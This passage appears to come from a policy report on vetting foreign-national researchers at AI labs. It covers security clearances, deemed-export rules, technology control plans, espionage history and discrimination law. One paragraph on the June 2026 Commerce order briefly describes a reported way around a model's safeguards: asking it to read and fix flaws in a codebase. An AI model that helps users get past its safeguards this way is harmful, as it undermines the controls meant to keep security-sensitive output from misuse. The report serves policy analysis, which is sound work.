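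MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, sorted researchers by where they took their first degree. According to Khawam and Schnabel, it found that 38 percent of those who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had studied in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. They also report that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. The 38 percent figure is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier edition of MacroPolo's tracker gave the same figure for a narrower group, top researchers already working in the United States.

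The same person can count as foreign by one measure and American by another:

| Researcher | Foreign-born | Foreign-educated | Non-citizen | "Foreign person" in export law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naturalized citizen with a Chinese degree** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Saudi green-card holder with a US degree** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Indian visa holder with a US degree** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
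| **Ohio native with a British degree** | No | Yes | No | No |

No frontier lab publishes the citizenship of its staff. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, estimated that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens, and said some were Chinese nationals. She also said only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). The example lab's 40 percent is therefore an assumption, and the figure at a real lab could be much higher or lower.

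### Why the government rarely clears non-citizens

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, generally limits clearances to US citizens. This limit also applies to green card holders, who can live and work in the country permanently.

The order allows one exception, the Limited Access Authorization. An agency can use it to give a non-citizen some classified information under these conditions:

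- The person has special expertise that the agency needs.
- The access covers a specific project and goes no higher than Secret.
- The government could release the same information to the person's own country.
- Investigators can examine the past ten years of the person's life.

The authorization can't cover Top Secret material, nuclear weapons design or intelligence reports. The US government shares a lot of classified information with Britain and hardly any with China, so a British specialist might qualify for a joint defense project, but a Chinese specialist almost never could.

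The authorization would do little for an AI lab because, like a clearance, it covers only the government's secrets. Agencies also rarely grant it, and a researcher who moved to a different classified project would need a new one.

### Records and relatives abroad

The ten-year condition exists because American investigators can get court, police and credit records in the United States but can't order a foreign police force or bank to hand over its files. Friendly governments often cooperate. A request to China or Russia would reveal to that country's security services that one of its citizens was about to get sensitive work, and the answer might be false.

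A researcher who arrived in the United States for a doctorate at 24 will not have ten years of American records until the age of 34. Until then, a lab can call foreign universities and former employers, read published papers and check the person's account against them. These checks can expose an invented degree, but they are unlikely to reveal a secret arrangement with an intelligence service.

Long residence also offers only limited reassurance. Alfozan had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026).

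A foreign government that can't reach a researcher directly can pressure them through relatives at home. Police can visit the parents, stop a sister from leaving the country or threaten a family business. In 2017 Chinese officials flew the elderly father of a former Chinese official to New Jersey to press his son to return to China, according to evidence in a trial that ended with three convictions in 2023. The aim was to get a fugitive home, but the same method could work on an engineer with access to secrets.

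Critics of foreign hiring often cite China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The law shows what Beijing may demand, but few researchers in California would obey because of the statute alone. The threat to their families is more serious, and it doesn't depend on the researcher's citizenship. An American with parents in Shanghai is easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in San Jose. SEAD 4's foreign-influence guideline covers such ties for this reason.

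### Foreign nationals at the Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department has decades of experience with this problem. Three of its 17 national laboratories design nuclear weapons, but much of the research across the 17 is unclassified, and together they host thousands of foreign scientists.

Under the department's rules for unclassified access, a laboratory records each foreign national's identity, immigration status and reason for coming. Specialists in security, export control and counterintelligence review the request, and an official at the site approves or rejects it. The government checks its counterintelligence records for information on anyone who comes from a country it considers sensitive or would work on a sensitive subject. A named host is responsible for each visitor.

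The department forbids its staff and contractors from joining talent-recruitment programs run by the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since April 2025, a federal law has also generally barred citizens of those countries from the nonpublic areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants unless the department grants a waiver.

Some lawmakers consider this too lax. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited department data for fiscal year 2025, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026):

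| Type of access by Chinese nationals | Number |
|---|---|
| **Short-term visits** | About 1,900 |
| **Long-term research assignments** | About 1,300 |
| **Formal employment positions** | About 2,100 |
| **Uses of research facilities, in person or remotely** | More than 5,000 |

The senators called this "systemic exposure" and want Congress to pass their Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act, which would restrict access for nationals of adversarial countries. Their figures count people who could take something, without showing how many did or how many worked on anything sensitive. In their letter, the senators asked the department whether Chinese nationals could reach export-controlled technology.

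An AI lab could copy the department's review by several specialists, and the department's ban on talent programs would fit a lab's rules on outside work. A lab can't search government counterintelligence records by itself, although NSPM-11 might allow agencies to help.

### Deemed exports

Export law already limits what some foreign employees of private companies may see. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the Commerce Department treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing someone a screen or explaining a design aloud can count as a release.

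A lab would apply the rule in five steps:

1. It decides whether the technology is controlled. Published research isn't.
2. It lists the foreign persons who would receive it. Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons.
3. It looks up whether exporting that technology to each person's country requires a license.
4. It checks for exceptions. Khawam and Schnabel note that some cover nationals of partner countries, but that nothing comparable covers nationals of China.
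5. It applies for a license for each remaining person, including a résumé, and keeps them away from the technology until the department decides.

AI models complicate the first step. An engineer might ask an unreleased model a question and get an answer that is controlled technology, even though no file on the lab's servers contained it. Khawam and Schnabel are most concerned about tests of whether a model can help with hacking or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because anyone running one could see controlled information.

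The State Department has separate, stricter rules for military technology, and its policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A lab often can't predict which set of rules a model's answer will fall under, so Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping some employees out of weapons-related tests altogether while letting them use the model for other work.

### Technology control plans

Companies that make aircraft, chips and weapons use a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what, to comply with these rules. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and regular self-evaluation.

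The company first finds out where its controlled technology is and which jobs need it. It then checks the immigration status of the people in those jobs, gets any licenses they need, and sets up locks and computer permissions to match. Managers explain the limits to each restricted employee and their colleagues, who might otherwise break the law by helping them. Finally, the company checks its access records to see whether people kept to the limits.

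Ordinary access logs, which show the files someone opened, would not be enough for an AI lab, because a model can produce controlled information on request. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging the questions staff ask a model and the answers they get. These logs would also help an insider-threat team, but they would record a great deal about how people think and work, so the lab would need to limit who can read them.

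With good planning, a lab can keep the number of licenses small. Suppose 100 of the example lab's staff run weapons-related and hacking tests, and 40 of them are non-citizens. If half of those 40 hold green cards, only the other 20 are foreign persons. The lab would need at most 20 licenses for this work, or it could move those 20 people to other tests.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Export law can quickly shut out foreign employees. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

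Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

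The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the model had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities this way, which other public models could find too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position within two days.

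Anthropic's foreign staff lost access because the order covered every foreign person and made no exception for employees. None of the published reasons concerned their conduct. The order's exact reach is unclear. Anthropic described it as covering foreign nationals, but Khawam and Schnabel use the legal term "foreign persons", which would not have included green-card holders.

Lawyers questioned whether the department had the authority to do this. Most customers use a model remotely without receiving a copy, and export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't control remote access. The dispute never reached a ruling, because the department lifted the controls on June 30 after negotiations with Anthropic.

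The order also worried people at other companies. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that if it became general policy, developing frontier models at all might become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them at every major lab. Khawam and Schnabel cite reporting by The Information that officials had already floated a ban on foreign employees using frontier models, but left it out of an executive order that month because industry objected.

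If a similar order halved the work of the example lab's 880 non-citizens in sensitive posts for 18 days, the lab would lose about $8.7 million. A lab with a technology control plan would at least know which employees the order covered and could keep the models running for the others.

### What the Pentagon said about Anthropic's staff

The Pentagon had also raised the issue of foreign employees in its earlier dispute with Anthropic, which it designated a supply-chain risk in early March 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In court papers that month, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cited the company's reliance on staff with ties to China as one of the department's concerns, according to the article quoted by Slashdot.

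The timing makes this explanation less convincing. Anthropic sued on March 9, so Michael wrote his court papers after the decision they defended. His original risk memo, dated March 2, ended with a list of what had raised the risk: Anthropic's contract terms, its demand for a say in operations, its statements to the press and its questions about one military operation. The list does not include foreign staff, as quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

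DCSA had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and the court found no documented supply-chain concern before the contract dispute. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August on most of its claims and said the government's reasons appeared to be pretexts. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

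Anthropic's answer on foreign staff was incomplete. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business, replied that the company's personnel go through government clearance vetting, according to AIChief, a news site. That can be true of only some of them, since non-citizens can't normally get a clearance. His reply is a good answer about people who work on classified projects, but it doesn't cover foreign researchers who train the underlying model.

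If employing foreign staff were enough to make a lab too risky for the military, Anthropic's competitors would be too risky as well. Michael's concern may be sincere, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

### Nationality as a predictor of spying

The scientists who gave the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos included both a German refugee, Klaus Fuchs, and an American, Ted Hall. Hall grew up in New York and joined the project from Harvard at 18. He offered his help to the Soviets in 1944 because he feared an American monopoly on the weapon. The FBI later identified him from decoded Soviet messages, but the government never prosecuted him, partly because it didn't want to reveal that it could read them.

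Historians know of two more Soviet spies at Los Alamos, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, and both were Americans by birth. A rule against foreigners would therefore have stopped one of the four. It would also have excluded some of the wider project's best scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

Four people are too few to establish a rate, and larger counts suggest the opposite. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as committing espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60 percent were foreign-born, although immigrants made up about an eighth of the population. His count includes crimes such as illegal exports, which often involve people with business abroad, and it groups naturalized citizens with visitors.

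Records of spies inside the government are also no basis for comparing citizens with foreigners who have the same access, because the government gave clearances almost entirely to citizens. Ames, Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira were all US citizens, which shows only that citizenship is a poor guarantee of loyalty.

Investigators' suspicions also affect the figures. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist whose case led to the Energy Department's polygraph program, was a US citizen from Taiwan. The government suspected him of giving China the design of a nuclear warhead. It charged him with 59 counts, none of them for espionage, and held him in solitary confinement for about nine months. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information, and the judge apologized to him for how the government had treated him.

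Lee had broken serious rules by copying weapons codes onto portable tapes, several of which investigators never found. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said officials had focused on Lee largely because of his ethnicity. The official who led the original inquiry denied this. Whatever their motive, officials settled on one suspect before establishing that the information had come from Los Alamos. The FBI made a similar mistake with Brian Kelley.

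The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage, but many of the initiative's cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding rather than theft. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

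Some of the China Initiative cases were strong. A jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. Others failed. In January 2022, the Justice Department dropped its charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and US citizen, and it ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, the department's national security chief, said that he had found no decisions based on bias but that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

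Nationality is probably some evidence of risk, since foreign governments find it easier to approach their own citizens. But it is a crude substitute for facts a lab can ask about directly, such as who pays the person, whom they report to and which relatives a government could threaten.

### What discrimination law allows

Even a lab that wanted to hire only citizens would run into three federal laws.

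The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers from rejecting or firing citizens, refugees, asylees or recent green-card holders because of their citizenship. Green-card holders can lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship soon after becoming eligible, and people on temporary work visas don't have it. An employer may still limit a job to citizens when a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. A lab could therefore restrict a team to citizens for a classified contract, but not because of a general worry about China.

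Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on national origin. It doesn't ban citizenship rules as such, but it does ban those that serve as a cover for excluding people from particular countries. It has its own national-security exception for jobs subject to security requirements under a statute or executive order.

Section 1981, a civil rights law from the Reconstruction era, protects the right to make contracts. Federal courts in California have applied it to discrimination against non-citizens, so it may help visa holders whom the immigration law does not protect. In 2024 the appeals court for the western states ruled that the law also protects US citizens, in a suit by a man who said Meta preferred visa holders because it could pay them less.

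Export rules do not generally excuse employers who discriminate against non-citizens. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department said the company had used export compliance to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents. The department also sued SpaceX that year for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and asylees, whom export law treats like citizens. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the government dropped the case in 2025.

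The safest course for a lab is to base its questions on the job and ask them of everyone in that job. If it reviews the foreign contacts of people on secret projects, it should question both Mei and a colleague born in Ohio. This is also better for security, because a review limited to foreigners would not have covered Hall.

### The debate after the OpenAI arrest

Alfozan's arrest in October 2026 brought these questions into public debate. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, renewed their calls for technology companies to focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". By the end of the month, advocacy groups were warning about foreign nationals at OpenAI, Google and Nvidia (Casiano, 2026, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates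 warn*).

An OpenAI employee told *The Washington Post* that staff had discussed whether the arrest might lead the Trump administration to press the company not to hire foreigners. Mulligan had argued for nearly the opposite in April, calling foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asking for a faster route to citizenship. Dwoskin and colleagues noted that Trump had recently given national medals to six technology leaders, five of them immigrants.

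The arrest is weak evidence for either side, since it involves only one of thousands of employees. An anonymous former CIA official called it "probably the tip of the iceberg", but gave no public evidence. The case is more useful for testing specific proposals. Neither a ban on visa holders nor the deemed-export rule would have affected the arrested man, because he had a green card.

### Excluding the example lab's non-citizens

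Suppose the example lab replaced all 880 non-citizens in its sensitive posts with equally skilled citizens. The benefit would depend on how much likelier non-citizens are to spy, which nobody knows. If *s* is the non-citizens' share of the posts and *k* is their risk relative to citizens, the expected number of spies would fall by:

1 − 1 / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

The table sets *s* at 40 percent. The last row also assumes that the lab expects two spies among its 2,200 sensitive staff, as in the earlier polygraph example.

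| | Same risk as citizens | 3 times the risk | 10 times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of spies who are non-citizens** | 40% | 67% | 87% |
| **Fall in expected spies after replacement** | 0% | 44% | 78% |
| **Innocent people removed per spy** | 1,099 | 659 | 505 |

If non-citizens and citizens are equally likely to spy, replacing all the non-citizens with citizens would not reduce the risk. Even if non-citizens are ten times as likely to spy, the lab would remove about 500 innocent people for each spy. The table also overstates the benefit of exclusion, because it doesn't account for foreign governments responding by recruiting more Americans.

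If the lab moved the 880 people to less sensitive work and got half as much value from them, it would lose $176 million a year before paying for replacements. It might not find 880 equally skilled citizens at any price, since every other lab would be looking for them too.

A narrower rule would be much cheaper. If the lab cut its weight custodians to 30, about 12 would be non-citizens. Moving only those 12 would cost $2.4 million a year by the same calculation, and it would keep foreign governments from pressing their own citizens for direct access to the weights. But unless a law or government contract required the move, some of the 12 could bring discrimination claims against the lab.

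### Whether exclusion sends talent to rivals

Opponents of exclusion argue that the people American labs turn away will work for competitors. They often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government revoked his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties, then kept him in the country for five years before letting him leave for China. He later led China's missile program.

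Yu Xie of Princeton and his colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022. Some 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. They also found that departures had risen after the China Initiative began, though the pandemic and better jobs in China may explain part of the increase. Khawam and Schnabel describe a Chinese recruitment program called Qiming, and say that Beijing has also approached leading researchers with no ties to China.

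Other evidence suggests that most people stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, after the China Initiative and years of US-China tension, 87 were still at US institutions. High pay, good colleagues and access to computing power may outweigh a hostile political climate.

But those researchers could still do the work they had come for. A ban on sensitive posts would take away one of their main reasons to stay, so Carnegie's figure probably understates how many would leave. Not all of them would go to China, since labs in London, Paris and Toronto also compete for them.

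Exclusion also creates a security risk. The 880 people already know many of the example lab's methods. If a tenth of them left for foreign competitors, 88 people would take that knowledge with them, and at least some would feel they owed the lab nothing. Excluding future hires is less risky because they don't yet know the lab's secrets.

### Judging contacts and conduct

Khawam and Schnabel favor graded access, in which the depth of vetting depends on what a person can reach. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government sanctions lists. People who use unreleased models or run dangerous tests would get a review of their "substantive contacts", a term from the State Department's rules on military technology. It covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. The few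 who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face a check modeled on a security clearance.

Those State Department rules provide a precedent, because under them nationality alone does not bar someone from access. They are less useful for judging how well such reviews work, since no public study shows how often the reviews expose spies, and a trained agent would hide the contacts that matter.

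Applied to the example lab's 880 non-citizens, graded access might look like this:

| Group | Non-citizens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight custodians** | 12 | Contacts review, interviews, finances and continuing checks |
| **Staff on five secret projects** | 120 | Contacts review and interviews |
| **Others with deep access to unreleased models** | 748 | Contacts review |

To comply with discrimination law, the lab would give the same checks to the 1,320 citizens in sensitive posts. Reviewing the contacts of 2,200 people at eight hours per person would take 17,600 hours, or more than eight people working for a year. Some ties would be harmless, such as a weekly call to a grandmother in Chengdu. The lab would ask about others, such as an unexplained salary from a foreign institute, and might move the person to different work.

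Suppose the reviews led the lab to restrict a tenth of its non-citizens. That would affect 88 people and cost $17.6 million a year in lost work, a tenth of the cost of excluding all non-citizens. If non-citizens were three times as likely as citizens to spy, the reviews would have to stop 44 percent of all spies to match the benefit of replacing every non-citizen. They might not manage that, but they would give honest employees a chance to explain suspicious ties, which exclusion by citizenship does not.

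Alfozan worked part-time for a venture fund that invests in the Middle East, and said on a podcast that he belonged to a group advising Saudi organizations. A contacts review could easily have found both ties. But the lab might never have reviewed him, because he was a product engineer. Even if it had, these ties alone would not have shown that he was dishonest, since many honest immigrants help companies in their home countries.

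### Allied clearances and faster citizenship

Another proposal would bring more foreigners into the existing system by having labs accept clearances from close allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia, whose agencies can search records in their own countries that American agencies can't. The State Department's rules already let some companies rely on a clearance from an employee's own government.

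The Fuchs case shows the risk of relying on an ally's clearance. Fuchs became a British subject in 1942 and joined the American project with a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. British officials had evidence of his Communist past but gave it too little weight. Because an ally's clearance depends on the quality of its investigation, the lab would want to know what the ally had checked and when.

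Coverage would also be patchy. A British researcher who has never worked for the British government probably has no clearance, and the government has little reason to investigate someone for a private job in San Francisco. The arrangement would not cover researchers from China or India. If a tenth of the example lab's 880 non-citizens came from close allies and half of those could get a clearance at home, it would cover 44 people.

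Faster citizenship would help more of them. A new citizen can apply for a clearance and no longer counts as a foreign person in export law. Most immigrants must hold a green card for five years before they can naturalize, and applicants from India and China often wait many years for the green card. A federal law waives some of these requirements for people who make an extraordinary contribution to national security, but only five people a year can qualify, so naturalizing the example lab's 880 non-citizens this way would take at least 176 years.

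Congress could raise the limit for AI researchers, as Mulligan's proposal implies, and require a full background investigation first. Some Chinese researchers would decline US citizenship because China doesn't recognize dual nationality and they would have to give up their Chinese citizenship. For those who accepted, the investigation would improve security more than the change of citizenship would. Mei has been a citizen since 2023, but an adjudicator would still have to ask about her parents in Shanghai.
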